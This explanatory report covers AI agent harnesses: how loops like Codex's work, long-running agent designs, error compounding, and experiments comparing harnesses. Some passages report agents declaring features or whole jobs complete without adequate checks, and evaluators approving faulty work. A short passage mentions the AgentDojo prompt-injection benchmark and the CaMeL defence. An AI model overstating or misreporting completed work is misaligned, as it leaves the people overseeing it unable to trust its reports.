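# How agent harnesses and scaffolding affect AI progress and economic output

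## What an agent harness is and how it could raise output

An agent harness, or scaffold, is the software around an AI model that lets it carry out a task in many steps. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns another. It keeps no memory between calls. It can write a request to open a file or run a program, but, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains, other software has to execute the request. That software is the harness, and the model and harness together make up an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses for programming.

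Developers can rewrite a harness in days, whereas training a new model takes months and a lot of computing power. If a better harness gets much more out of the same model, AI has a source of progress besides training. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports a case in which GPT-6 Astra found no new proof of a known result in algebraic geometry, even with an expert's guidance, but found one unaided in 20 hours when run inside a harness named Pharos. Liu works on these systems and selected the paper's cases, so they show that large gains occur but are weak evidence of how often.

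Definitions of an agent harness differ in their details. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a harness, and divides the harness into six parts: what the model observes, how the harness assembles its context (the text the model sees on a given call), the control loop, the available actions, stored state, and verification. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that reach something outside the model; active management of the context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. The term excludes changes to the model's weights. It also excludes the "evaluation harness", an older use of the word for software that sets an agent test tasks and grades the results. Some engineers use "scaffold"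 for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that executes actions, but most treat the two words as synonyms.

### One run of a coding agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what Codex does when a programmer gives it a request, such as fixing a bug in an application's login code. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling each one, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the project's own instruction files, the current directory and, last, the request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file's contents. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

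The cycle may repeat dozens or hundreds of times. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives a version of this example in which the agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see which fail, edits the code, runs the tests again, corrects an error that a style checker found, runs the tests once more and commits the change. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. This is a weak stopping rule, because the bare loop doesn't verify that the bug is gone, and the tests run only if the model makes a tool call to run them.

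If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the prompt and the harness resends the whole prompt each time, the model processes about 5 million tokens over 100 steps, although the final transcript holds only 100,000. Codex avoids most of this repeated work by adding only to the end of the prompt, which lets the server reuse its earlier computation, so the work grows roughly in line with the number of steps. Changing the list of tools halfway through a session prevents this reuse, so the next call takes much more computation. The context window, which is the most text a model can handle in one call, also limits the prompt's length. When the transcript passes a set threshold, Codex "compacts" it, replacing the history with a shorter substitute from which the agent continues.

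### What each part repairs

Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, recommends adding each component in response to a failure, and doubts that a component belongs in the harness if nobody can name the behaviour it should produce. Tools clearly meet this test, since without them the model can only give advice. A general command line covers most needs, and Osmani prefers a few focused tools to a large set because each tool's description takes up room in every prompt.

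Models reason worse as their context fills, so it helps to keep room free. A harness can do this by compacting the history, saving a long log to disk and showing the model only the beginning and end, or withholding specialised instructions until a task needs them. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when the model could filter the output of its own tools.

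Retries let an agent recover from some errors. The harness reruns a call that failed for a temporary reason, or gives the model the error message so it can correct its edit. Version control, which stores earlier versions of the code, also lets the agent undo a bad change and start again from a version that worked.

Long projects do not fit into one context window, so an agent has to work in sessions, each of which begins with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers working in shifts without knowing what happened on the shift before. When the company's engineers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a brief request to build a copy of the claude.ai website, compaction alone was not enough. The agent tried to build everything at once, ran out of context partway and left a half-written feature with no notes for the next session. Later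 in the project, a new session would find several features working and report that the job was done.

The engineers' remedy was mostly to have the model keep written records for later sessions. In the first session, called the "initializer", the model expands the request into a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and each marked as failing. It also writes a script that starts the application, and creates a progress file and a version history. In every later session, the model reads the progress file, the history and the feature list, starts the application, and checks that the basics still work. It then builds one failing feature, tests it in a browser as a user would, marks it as passing, saves the change and leaves a note. All sessions use the same model and tools, but the initializer has a different opening prompt. The feature list is in JSON, a rigid data format,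 because the model was less likely to overwrite it than a list in ordinary formatted text.

Anthropic included browser testing because the model had been marking features as complete after checks that missed obvious faults. Anthropic calls the improvement dramatic, but ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) points out that Anthropic gives no completion rates or costs, so its account describes a mechanism but doesn't measure its effect.

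A later Anthropic post, *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes a harness that makes more use of verification and of subagents, which are separate runs of a model with their own instructions and context. Agents had reviewed their own work too favourably, so the new harness split the job among a planner that expanded the request into a specification, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that operated the finished application and reported faults back. Early versions of the evaluator found real bugs but approved the result anyway. In one comparison, a single agent and the full harness each built a program for making video games. The single agent's version looked plausible, but its games did not respond to the keyboard. The harness's version produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) report in *How to Build Agents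 That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the harness's run took about six hours and cost about $200. The comparison covers only one pair of runs, and the person who built the harness judged the results.

Some of these repairs soon became unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared its context limit, so the engineers had cleared the context between sessions. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and they dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6 they also stopped dividing the work into one feature at a time, but the planner and evaluator were still useful. The value of a harness component therefore depends on the model, and a figure measured on last year's model may not hold for this year's.

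### From pasted snippets to long runs

Before agents, programmers did the harness's work by hand. With a chatbot, they copied the suggested code into an editor, ran it, and pasted any errors back into the chat. Code completion removed the copying by suggesting the next lines inside the editor, but programmers still ran and checked everything. Rubric Labs' *How does Claude Code actually work* sorts coding tools by how much of the cycle of gathering information, acting and verifying each one takes over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff pasted chatbot snippets from 2023, in 2025 moved to agents that edited whole files, and by mid-2026 used agents that ran code and delegated hours of work to other agents.

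The idea of putting a model in a loop is older than this history suggests, and early results were disappointing. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, some people expected scaffolding to raise capabilities very quickly, perhaps as far as general intelligence, but this did not happen. The models of the time were bad at using what the loop gave them. Wilson recounts that early versions of Claude Code had trouble with simple shell commands; typical long runs later reached about 20 minutes, and then days. Models and harnesses both improved over that period, so the history alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

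### Four quantities between a harness and the economy

Claims about harnesses often slide from one measure to another. Four need to stay apart.

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent solves |
| Cost per finished task | All spending on attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of tasks finished |
| Output per worker | What a person with an agent produces in a given time |
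| Total output, or the pace of AI progress | What a firm or an economy produces, or how fast AI systems improve |

Two common benchmark scores are pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt, and pass@k, the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 30%, pass@5 is 83%. But the formula fails if the agent always solves the same 30% of tasks and never the others, because pass@5 is then still 30%.

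If the harness runs a reliable test after each attempt and stops at the first success, up to a limit of five attempts, its score rises from 30% to 83%, because it submits only one answer. The cost per finished task stays at 3.3 attempts, excluding the cost of the tests. The harness therefore finishes more tasks, which is valuable if people need them done, but it does not finish them more efficiently. Where no reliable test exists, a person has to read the candidate answers, which raises the real cost.

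Speeding up some tasks raises output per worker only as far as the rest of the job allows. A programmer who spends two fifths of the week writing code would produce at most two thirds more if writing code took no time. Someone still has to decide what to build and check the agent's work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic also found that workers who understood the problem better got more good work out of the agent.

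Even when each worker produces more, a bottleneck elsewhere can keep the organisation's total output from rising as much. As the number of code changes merged per day at Anthropic grew more than tenfold, the system that stores and combines everyone's changes became the company's biggest development bottleneck, and replacing it took five months. Some of the added output is work that nobody would have done before, such as clean-up that staff had put off for years. This work may be useful, but it is probably worth less per line than the work staff chose to do first.

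Gains can grow as well as shrink along the chain. The single agent's game maker had most of its features, but it was useless because users couldn't play the game. A modest improvement in reliability can turn an agent that needs constant supervision into one that a person can leave alone for an afternoon, even though its benchmark score would barely change.

### Two routes to faster AI progress

A better harness can speed up AI progress in two ways. First, it makes the current model more useful to everyone with access to it, as soon as they update their software. This raises what AI can do now but does not bring the next model sooner. Second, it makes AI researchers more productive, which raises the rate of progress if they then train better models sooner. The second effect can compound, because better models help build the next harness and the next model. In the extreme case, which Anthropic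 calls recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had not reached that point.

The routes overlap in training. Osmani notes that developers now train models inside the harnesses that will run them, so a technique that begins as a harness feature can become a skill of the next model. Prabaker and Wilson describe the same cycle at Anthropic, where engineers use the harness to make up for a model's weakness, train the model on it, and later remove the workaround. A gain from the harness one year can then appear as a gain from the model the next, so adding the two would count it twice.

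Success on the first route does not guarantee success on the second. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI research also needs computing power for experiments and good judgement about which ones to run. Anthropic reported that Claude was still much worse than its researchers at making those choices.

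## Why a fixed model can do more inside a program

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so a short answer from a single call can use only a limited amount of computation. A harness raises that limit by calling the model again. It can also store results between calls, such as a list of approaches that failed, and bring in facts the model could not work out by reasoning. *To Scaffold or Not to Scaffold* (Komesarook, 2026) gives the example of testing a product change on real users, where there is no result until somebody runs the test.

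Even without a harness, a model can use more computation by reasoning at length before it answers, and its written reasoning serves as memory within the call. A harness adds storage beyond the context window, exact execution of ordinary code, and the option to restart with a clean context.

Splitting up a task can also turn an unfamiliar problem into familiar pieces. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tested this in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026). Their harness keeps a long input outside the model's context and lets the model write code that sends short pieces of it to fresh model calls. They trained a model on short tasks, with and without harnesses, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often scored higher in training, but its gains carried over poorly to the longer tasks. With the harness, its scores on long tasks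 closely followed its scores on short ones. Simpler harnesses also did well when a short program could solve the task. The fresh model calls mattered most when each piece needed judgement, as in sorting a long list of questions by type.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If errors are independent, the model completes the task 36% of the time (0.95^20). If the harness checks each step and repairs half of the errors before the next step begins, each step comes out right 97.5% of the time, and the same model completes the task 60% of the time.

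This assumes that the check never damages correct work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) gives a formula without that assumption. Let p be the model's reliability on a step, c the share of errors that the check catches, and r the share of caught errors that the agent fixes. Let f be the share of correct steps that the check wrongly flags, and b the share of those false alarms that lead the agent to spoil the step. Reliability per step becomes p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr. In the example, correct steps outnumber errors 19 to 1, so a check that repairs half of the errors does net harm if it spoils more than about one correct step in 38.

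| Check after each step | Reliability per step | All 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Repairs half of the errors | 97.5% | 60% |
| Repairs 15% of the errors | 95.75% | 42% |
| Repairs half of the errors, spoils 5% of correct steps | 92.75% | 22% |

Checks used in practice can be weak. Dastidar tested one on 400 spreadsheet tasks, using a product made by Leni, the company behind the study. A spreadsheet program recalculated every formula, and a small model compared the values with the request. The check caught about 20% of failed tasks, and the agent fixed about 75% of those. This gives the 15% in the table, although Dastidar measured that rate on whole tasks and the table applies it to single steps. The full system scored 11 percentage points above the bare model, but the check contributed only 1.5 of those points, or six tasks. When the model that had written the spreadsheet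 also compared the values, the check added two successful tasks instead of six. The counts are small and come from a vendor, but they fit Anthropic's experience that agents review their own work too favourably.

Errors are also not independent, which can raise or lower the success rate. If half of all tasks never went wrong and the other half had steps that were 90% reliable, the average step would still be 95% reliable, but 56% of tasks would succeed. Error rates can also rise during a run, as the context fills or an early mistake causes later ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would imply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which draws together earlier experiments, rates the evidence that errors lead to more errors as moderate, because part of the pattern may reflect harder tasks.

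*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues instead that agents fail at long tasks because they rarely catch or undo the first mistake, not because they make more mistakes. Either way, catching and fixing mistakes early helps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a system that sustained a million-step task by splitting it up and controlling errors locally. If errors were independent, even a 50% chance of finishing such a task would require an uncorrected error rate of at most about one in 1.4 million steps.

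### Can a model learn to do without the harness?

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, studied this by training models to imitate a harness. They call a model inside its harness the teacher. The student is a model that learns from written records of the teacher's runs and then has to work without the harness.

The theorem concerns finding a path through a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. The model inside the harness only checks whether a link runs from one point to another, which takes a single table lookup. The harness runs a breadth-first search. It finds the points one link away from the start, then the points one link away from those, and so on, keeping a list of every point it has reached. With N points, the harness needs at most N² calls to the model and a few bits of memory per point,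 and it always determines whether a path to the target exists.

The student receives the whole table and must answer directly or after a short chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer), whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The student is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, it can solve only problems in a class called TC0, which circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Such a short chain of thought doesn't let it solve problems outside TC0, because a circuit of this kind can check every possible chain in parallel. Path-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, the problems that a machine able to guess can solve with very little memory. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC0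 does not contain all of NL. If so, no student of this kind can solve every path-finding problem, however much training it gets.

The theorem has a narrow scope. It depends on an unproved conjecture and concerns the worst case, so a student could still solve most graphs that come up in practice. A long enough chain of thought can also overcome the limit. For a graph of 1,000 points, the logarithm is about 20, while reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. The harness contains the whole search algorithm, so a lookup table could replace the model. The theorem proves that a program can build a powerful computation out of trivial calls, but it doesn't estimate how much a practical harness adds.

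The experiments used tiny transformers, with 0.68 million parameters, to write strings of 64 nested brackets of four types and to solve Sokoban puzzles on a five-by-five grid, in which a player pushes a box onto a target. Gai and colleagues also tested the models on unfamiliar mixes of problems, in which the rarer bracket types became common or the puzzles took more moves. In one harness, a verifier estimated the model's chance of reaching a valid answer after each new token or move, and the harness tended to undo steps that lowered that chance. Another harness, used only for Sokoban, ran a standard search algorithm called A* and used the model to pick the two most promising moves from each position.

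Student models of the same size as the model inside the teacher never matched the teacher's performance. Those that learned only from the teacher's records did worse than the original model without a harness, and those that started from the original model performed about as well as they had before training. Using twenty times as many records made almost no difference, and longer training added only a few points.

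The researchers then tried a simpler harness on the bracket task. When a verifier flagged a mistake, the harness deleted the last four tokens and the model rewrote them. On familiar strings, the original model scored 94.7%, the teacher with a perfect verifier 99.6%, and the best student 97.0%, which Gai and colleagues treat as recovering the teacher's accuracy. On the unfamiliar mix, the teacher scored 87.3% and the best student only 68.0%, little better than the original model's 65.0%. Even these students still needed a small part of the harness, because a program had to delete the tokens when they wrote a backtrack marker.

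Larger students did better. With the backtracking harness on Sokoban, the largest students, up to about eight times the size of the teacher's model, beat the teacher on both familiar and unfamiliar puzzles. With A*, larger students narrowed the gap with the teacher from 65 percentage points to 13, but none closed it. Longer reasoning also helped. On arithmetic expressions that take 20 steps to simplify, a model that had learned to write out 19 or 20 of the steps matched the harness, while models that had learned far fewer fell well short.

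The same gap appeared on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The largest harness had the model write 64 solutions and merge them in stages, which took 85 calls per problem. It solved 43.6%, against about 31% for the model alone and 36% for a student of the same size. A student with 4 billion parameters outscored the teacher, but this doesn't show that it learned the harness's method, because a larger model is likely to be better at mathematics anyway.

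### Is the gain temporary?

The gain from a harness may last only until the next model release, if the new model can do alone what the current one needs the harness for. Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, making this argument. Before reasoning models, developers built complicated systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Reasoning models made these systems unnecessary and often did better when given only the question. Brown expects the same to happen to today's scaffolds. Latent Space notes that people on both sides of this dispute tend to have a commercial interest in their position, because they sell either models or harnesses.

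Training can build what some harnesses provide into the model itself. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, developed specialised harnesses for spreadsheets, tasks across several apps, and working out which chemicals react to form a given product. A stronger model used each harness's guidance to correct a small model's proposed steps before they ran, and the researchers then trained the small model on the corrected runs. Without the specialised harness, the small model's average success rate rose from 23.3% to 44.3% after training, slightly above the 41.7% that the untrained model reached with it. The trained model also used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens per task, so this kind of training can cut the cost per finished task as well as raise the score.

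Gai and colleagues' same-size students did much worse, probably because they had the harder job of carrying out a whole search in one pass. The model in *Harness-Zero* kept a minimal harness with a loop and a command line, so it could still take many steps and store results in files. It mostly had to learn habits, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it. The training method may also matter. When Ye and colleagues tried plain imitation, which Gai and colleagues used, the small model stayed at 12% on the chemistry tasks or fell to 3%. Some of the gap that Gai and colleagues attribute to limited capacity could therefore come from this method, although larger students succeeded with it.

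In *Harness-Zero*, training did not transfer all of the harness's benefits to the model. On the chemistry tasks, the trained model reached 30%, while the untrained model with its harness reached 38%. That harness supplied knowledge of reactions and software for checking molecules, which are harder to learn from examples than a procedure. Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) similarly argue in *Training with Harnesses* that a model can learn to break down a problem and check its own work, but training cannot give it live access to the outside world. The harness can also hurt performance on skills the model has learned. Putting it back after training lowered their model's accuracy at sorting chemical reactions by type from 90.8% to 83.6%.

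Much of a harness exists for security, crash recovery and accountability rather than to make up for a weak model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps access credentials out of reach of the code Claude writes. It also stores each session's log outside both the model and the harness, so that a new harness can resume the work after a crash. Keeping credentials out of reach becomes more important as models improve, because it is riskier to assume that a more capable agent can't do much with narrow permissions. Komesarook adds audit trails and human approval, which organisations need for accountability however capable the model is.

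Such parts can even lower a benchmark score. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that a defence called CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 84% to 77% on AgentDojo, which tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. A company may still get more work out of the protected agent, because it can trust it with tasks it would not give to an unprotected one.

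New models may also make new harnesses worthwhile. After dropping parts of its harness for newer models, Anthropic concluded that better models change which harnesses are interesting without reducing how many there are. Its separate evaluator, for instance, was now worth using only on work at the edge of the model's ability. Some components become more useful as models improve. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% on BrowseComp however large its budget for compacting its history, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same set-up.

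Training and harness design can also work together. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to use their harness better, which improved its results on long tasks by 26.9% on average and roughly halved the tokens it used. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which an agent builds a library of skills, training moves those skills into the model's weights, and the agent starts again with the updated model and an empty library. Emptying the library frees context space and makes it easier for the agent to choose the right skill.

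The effect on economic growth depends on whether the gains that models absorb from harnesses add to what training would have achieved anyway. Suppose each new model doubles the work an agent can finish, and a good harness adds 20%. If the next model absorbs the harness and no new harness helps, users have only received part of the next doubling early. If every model allows a new harness worth 20%, but training would have taught the absorbed skills anyway, output is always 20% higher but grows no faster. If each harness instead teaches the next model something that training would have missed, output grows by a factor of 2.4 per generation rather than 2. After five generations, the absorbed gains alone make output about 2.5 times what it would have been. Ye and colleagues' results give this compounding some support, because imitating a stronger model did not teach their small model the same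 skills. However, the results cover only one small model and one round of training.

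## Experiments that keep the model and change the harness

The most direct way to measure what a harness adds is to compare one model's results on the same tasks in two harnesses. Researchers published many such comparisons in 2025 and 2026 and found gaps ranging from zero to almost 50 percentage points. In many of the comparisons with very large gaps, one harness worked badly with the model. When both harnesses work, the gap is usually below 10 points, but one harness can still cost several times as much per finished task as the other.

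### Large gaps

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports tests of 14 models on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random sample of 50 tasks from a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. The models ran in SWE-agent, which specialises in such repairs, and in HAL Generalist, a general-purpose harness. Some scores were much lower in HAL Generalist, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

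A gap of 34 points is 17 tasks out of 50, which is too large to attribute to chance. But the scores suggest that HAL Generalist suited some models very badly, not that a good harness generally adds 34 points. In that harness, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 42% of the tasks, while GPT-4.1 solved one and o3 solved none, at a cost of $586. A model that fixes about half of the faults in one harness and almost none in another probably had trouble with the second harness's interface.

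*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) set out its hypotheses and analysis before data collection. Five models answered 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general-assistant work such as web research and reading files, with three attempts per question in each of three harnesses. The first was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before acting. The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

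That 28-point gap excludes runs ruined by a software fault on the provider's side. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had a web browser where the other harnesses had a search tool, and it lacked a text editor, so the gap reflects differences in tools as well as in how each harness organised the work. All the models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, which probably made explicit planning more valuable than it would be to a model that reasons before it acts.

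*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on office work in several languages. The study gave eight models 67 tasks in four harnesses and scored each result against a weighted checklist. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four harnesses. Each score is from the best of three full runs. Taking the best of three attempts at each task instead shrinks the Opus 4.8 gap from 0.225 to 0.141, so inconsistent results partly explain its lower score in Codex.

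*How good is your harness?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a statistical method to separate the effects of the model and the harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. The benchmark has 89 tasks that agents carry out from a command line. The paper finds that picking the best harness raises the score about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports runs of four models in four harnesses on the same tasks, with four attempts each. The best harness depended on the model, and with MiniMax M3, OpenCode scored 18 points higher than DeepAgents. Guo and colleagues also find gaps between harnesses on the public leaderboard that exceed the usual error margins, but they conclude that an agent still needs a strong model to do well.

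### Small gaps

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent completes half the time. It mostly uses two general-purpose harnesses, Triframe and a version of ReAct. In Triframe, one subagent gives advice before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. In February 2026 METR checked whether these harnesses understate what models can do in the products programmers use. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with the same model in Triframe.

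METR tested the differences with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random samples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either. The comparison slightly favoured METR's own harnesses, because preliminary measurements suggested that each model had run in whichever of ReAct and Triframe suited it better.

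However, Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, on which the same model, Opus 4.5, solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired that benchmark, after finding that many of its tasks had faulty instructions or tests, and then ran three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in three harnesses. One of these, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The scores on 642 tasks were:

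| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. Harnesses can differ noticeably in success rate and still explain little of this variance, because luck and task difficulty dominate the outcome of a single run. For example, if one harness solved 45% of tasks and another solved 55%, the choice between them would explain only 1% of the variance.

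The model's larger share also depends heavily on Inkling. Without it, the two remaining models differ by 0.9 points on average and the harnesses by 0.8. Seven of the nine scores are above 90%, which leaves little room for a better harness to raise them.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that changing the harness affected token use much more than success rates. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Each harness also failed in similar ways with both models. OpenCode, for example, tended to idle until its time ran out.

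Scores also vary between identical runs, because models choose their words partly at random. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared this variation with the effects of switching harnesses and switching models. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran every model in at least one of them. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

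Four of the models also ran on 445 other tasks from the benchmark, which let Liu and Han rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, although Claude Code has far more features. A single run could still have been misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which would have counted as statistically significant on its own.

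Costs differed more between harnesses, though not for every model. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But mini-SWE-agent can still use more tokens in total, because some models take many more steps in it and it never shortens the conversation history.

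### Why the results differ

One reason is that some comparisons include a harness that barely works in the test. Researchers have to write an adapter, which is code that connects the harness to the benchmark's tasks and grading. Liu and Han point to *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), where one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Researchers who used the minimal adapter would have found a large "harness effect" that was caused by the adapter.

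A harness can also work well with one model and poorly with another. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands harness and 30% in the Pi harness, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in Pi. Which model scored higher therefore depended on the harness. Models also did not always score highest in their own developer's harness. Opus 5 got its highest score in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex.

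Some of these differences can be traced in the logs. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, and in 34 runs a command that never finished blocked the agent until the whole task timed out. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own time limits, which may be why it did well with Pi. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action, and this ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit command without the text to insert.

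Liu and Han found a similar case. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when a long response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

These gaps matter in practice because anyone who uses a badly matched model and harness loses that output. But a default time limit or a request to continue is easy to add. The gaps show how much output a mismatch can lose, but they are weak evidence of how much further engineering would improve a harness that already works.

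A related problem is that many papers report the gap between the best and worst harness, which a single weak harness can widen. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares seven harnesses on 274 tasks and reports gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, and 39.2 points for Qwen. For the three GPT-5.6 models, the gaps are 5.0 to 6.6 points, but they fall to 2.6 to 3.3 points without Nanobot, the weakest harness for all three.

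Whether the model or the harness matters more also depends on which models and harnesses researchers test. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models of very different strength, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in its developer's harness and in a shared one. After adjusting for the benchmark, the gap between best and worst was 45 points for models and 9 points for harnesses.

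Zhang and colleagues instead chose three models with nearly equal rankings. The simplest harness they used was deliberately bare, and the most elaborate had retries, self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness shifted each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model shifted scores by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

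That ratio has little meaning outside the experiment, because most of the difference between the models could be chance. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, as on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, three equally good models with two runs each would show a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the same as the three models in the experiment. The gain from the fuller harness is too large for chance to explain, but it was measured against a harness that lacks basic features such as retries and that most users would never choose.

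How much the harness matters also depends on the type of task. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with more elaborate harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, where a fix usually touches a few files, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent and 34.3% in OpenCode. On ProgramBench, where the agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, the same model scored 45.1 in mini-SWE-agent, 52.5 in OpenCode and 52.8 in Claude Code.

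Hu and colleagues added harness components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out which ones help on ProgramBench. Tools for reading and editing files raised the score by 3.5 to 4.6 points, depending on the model. Subagents with jobs specific to the benchmark, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised it by 4.5 to 5.9 points, but general-purpose subagents lowered it. Compressing the history cut the tokens in the prompts by more than half but lowered the score by 3.9 to 4.9 points, probably because the agent lost details of the requirements that it needed later.

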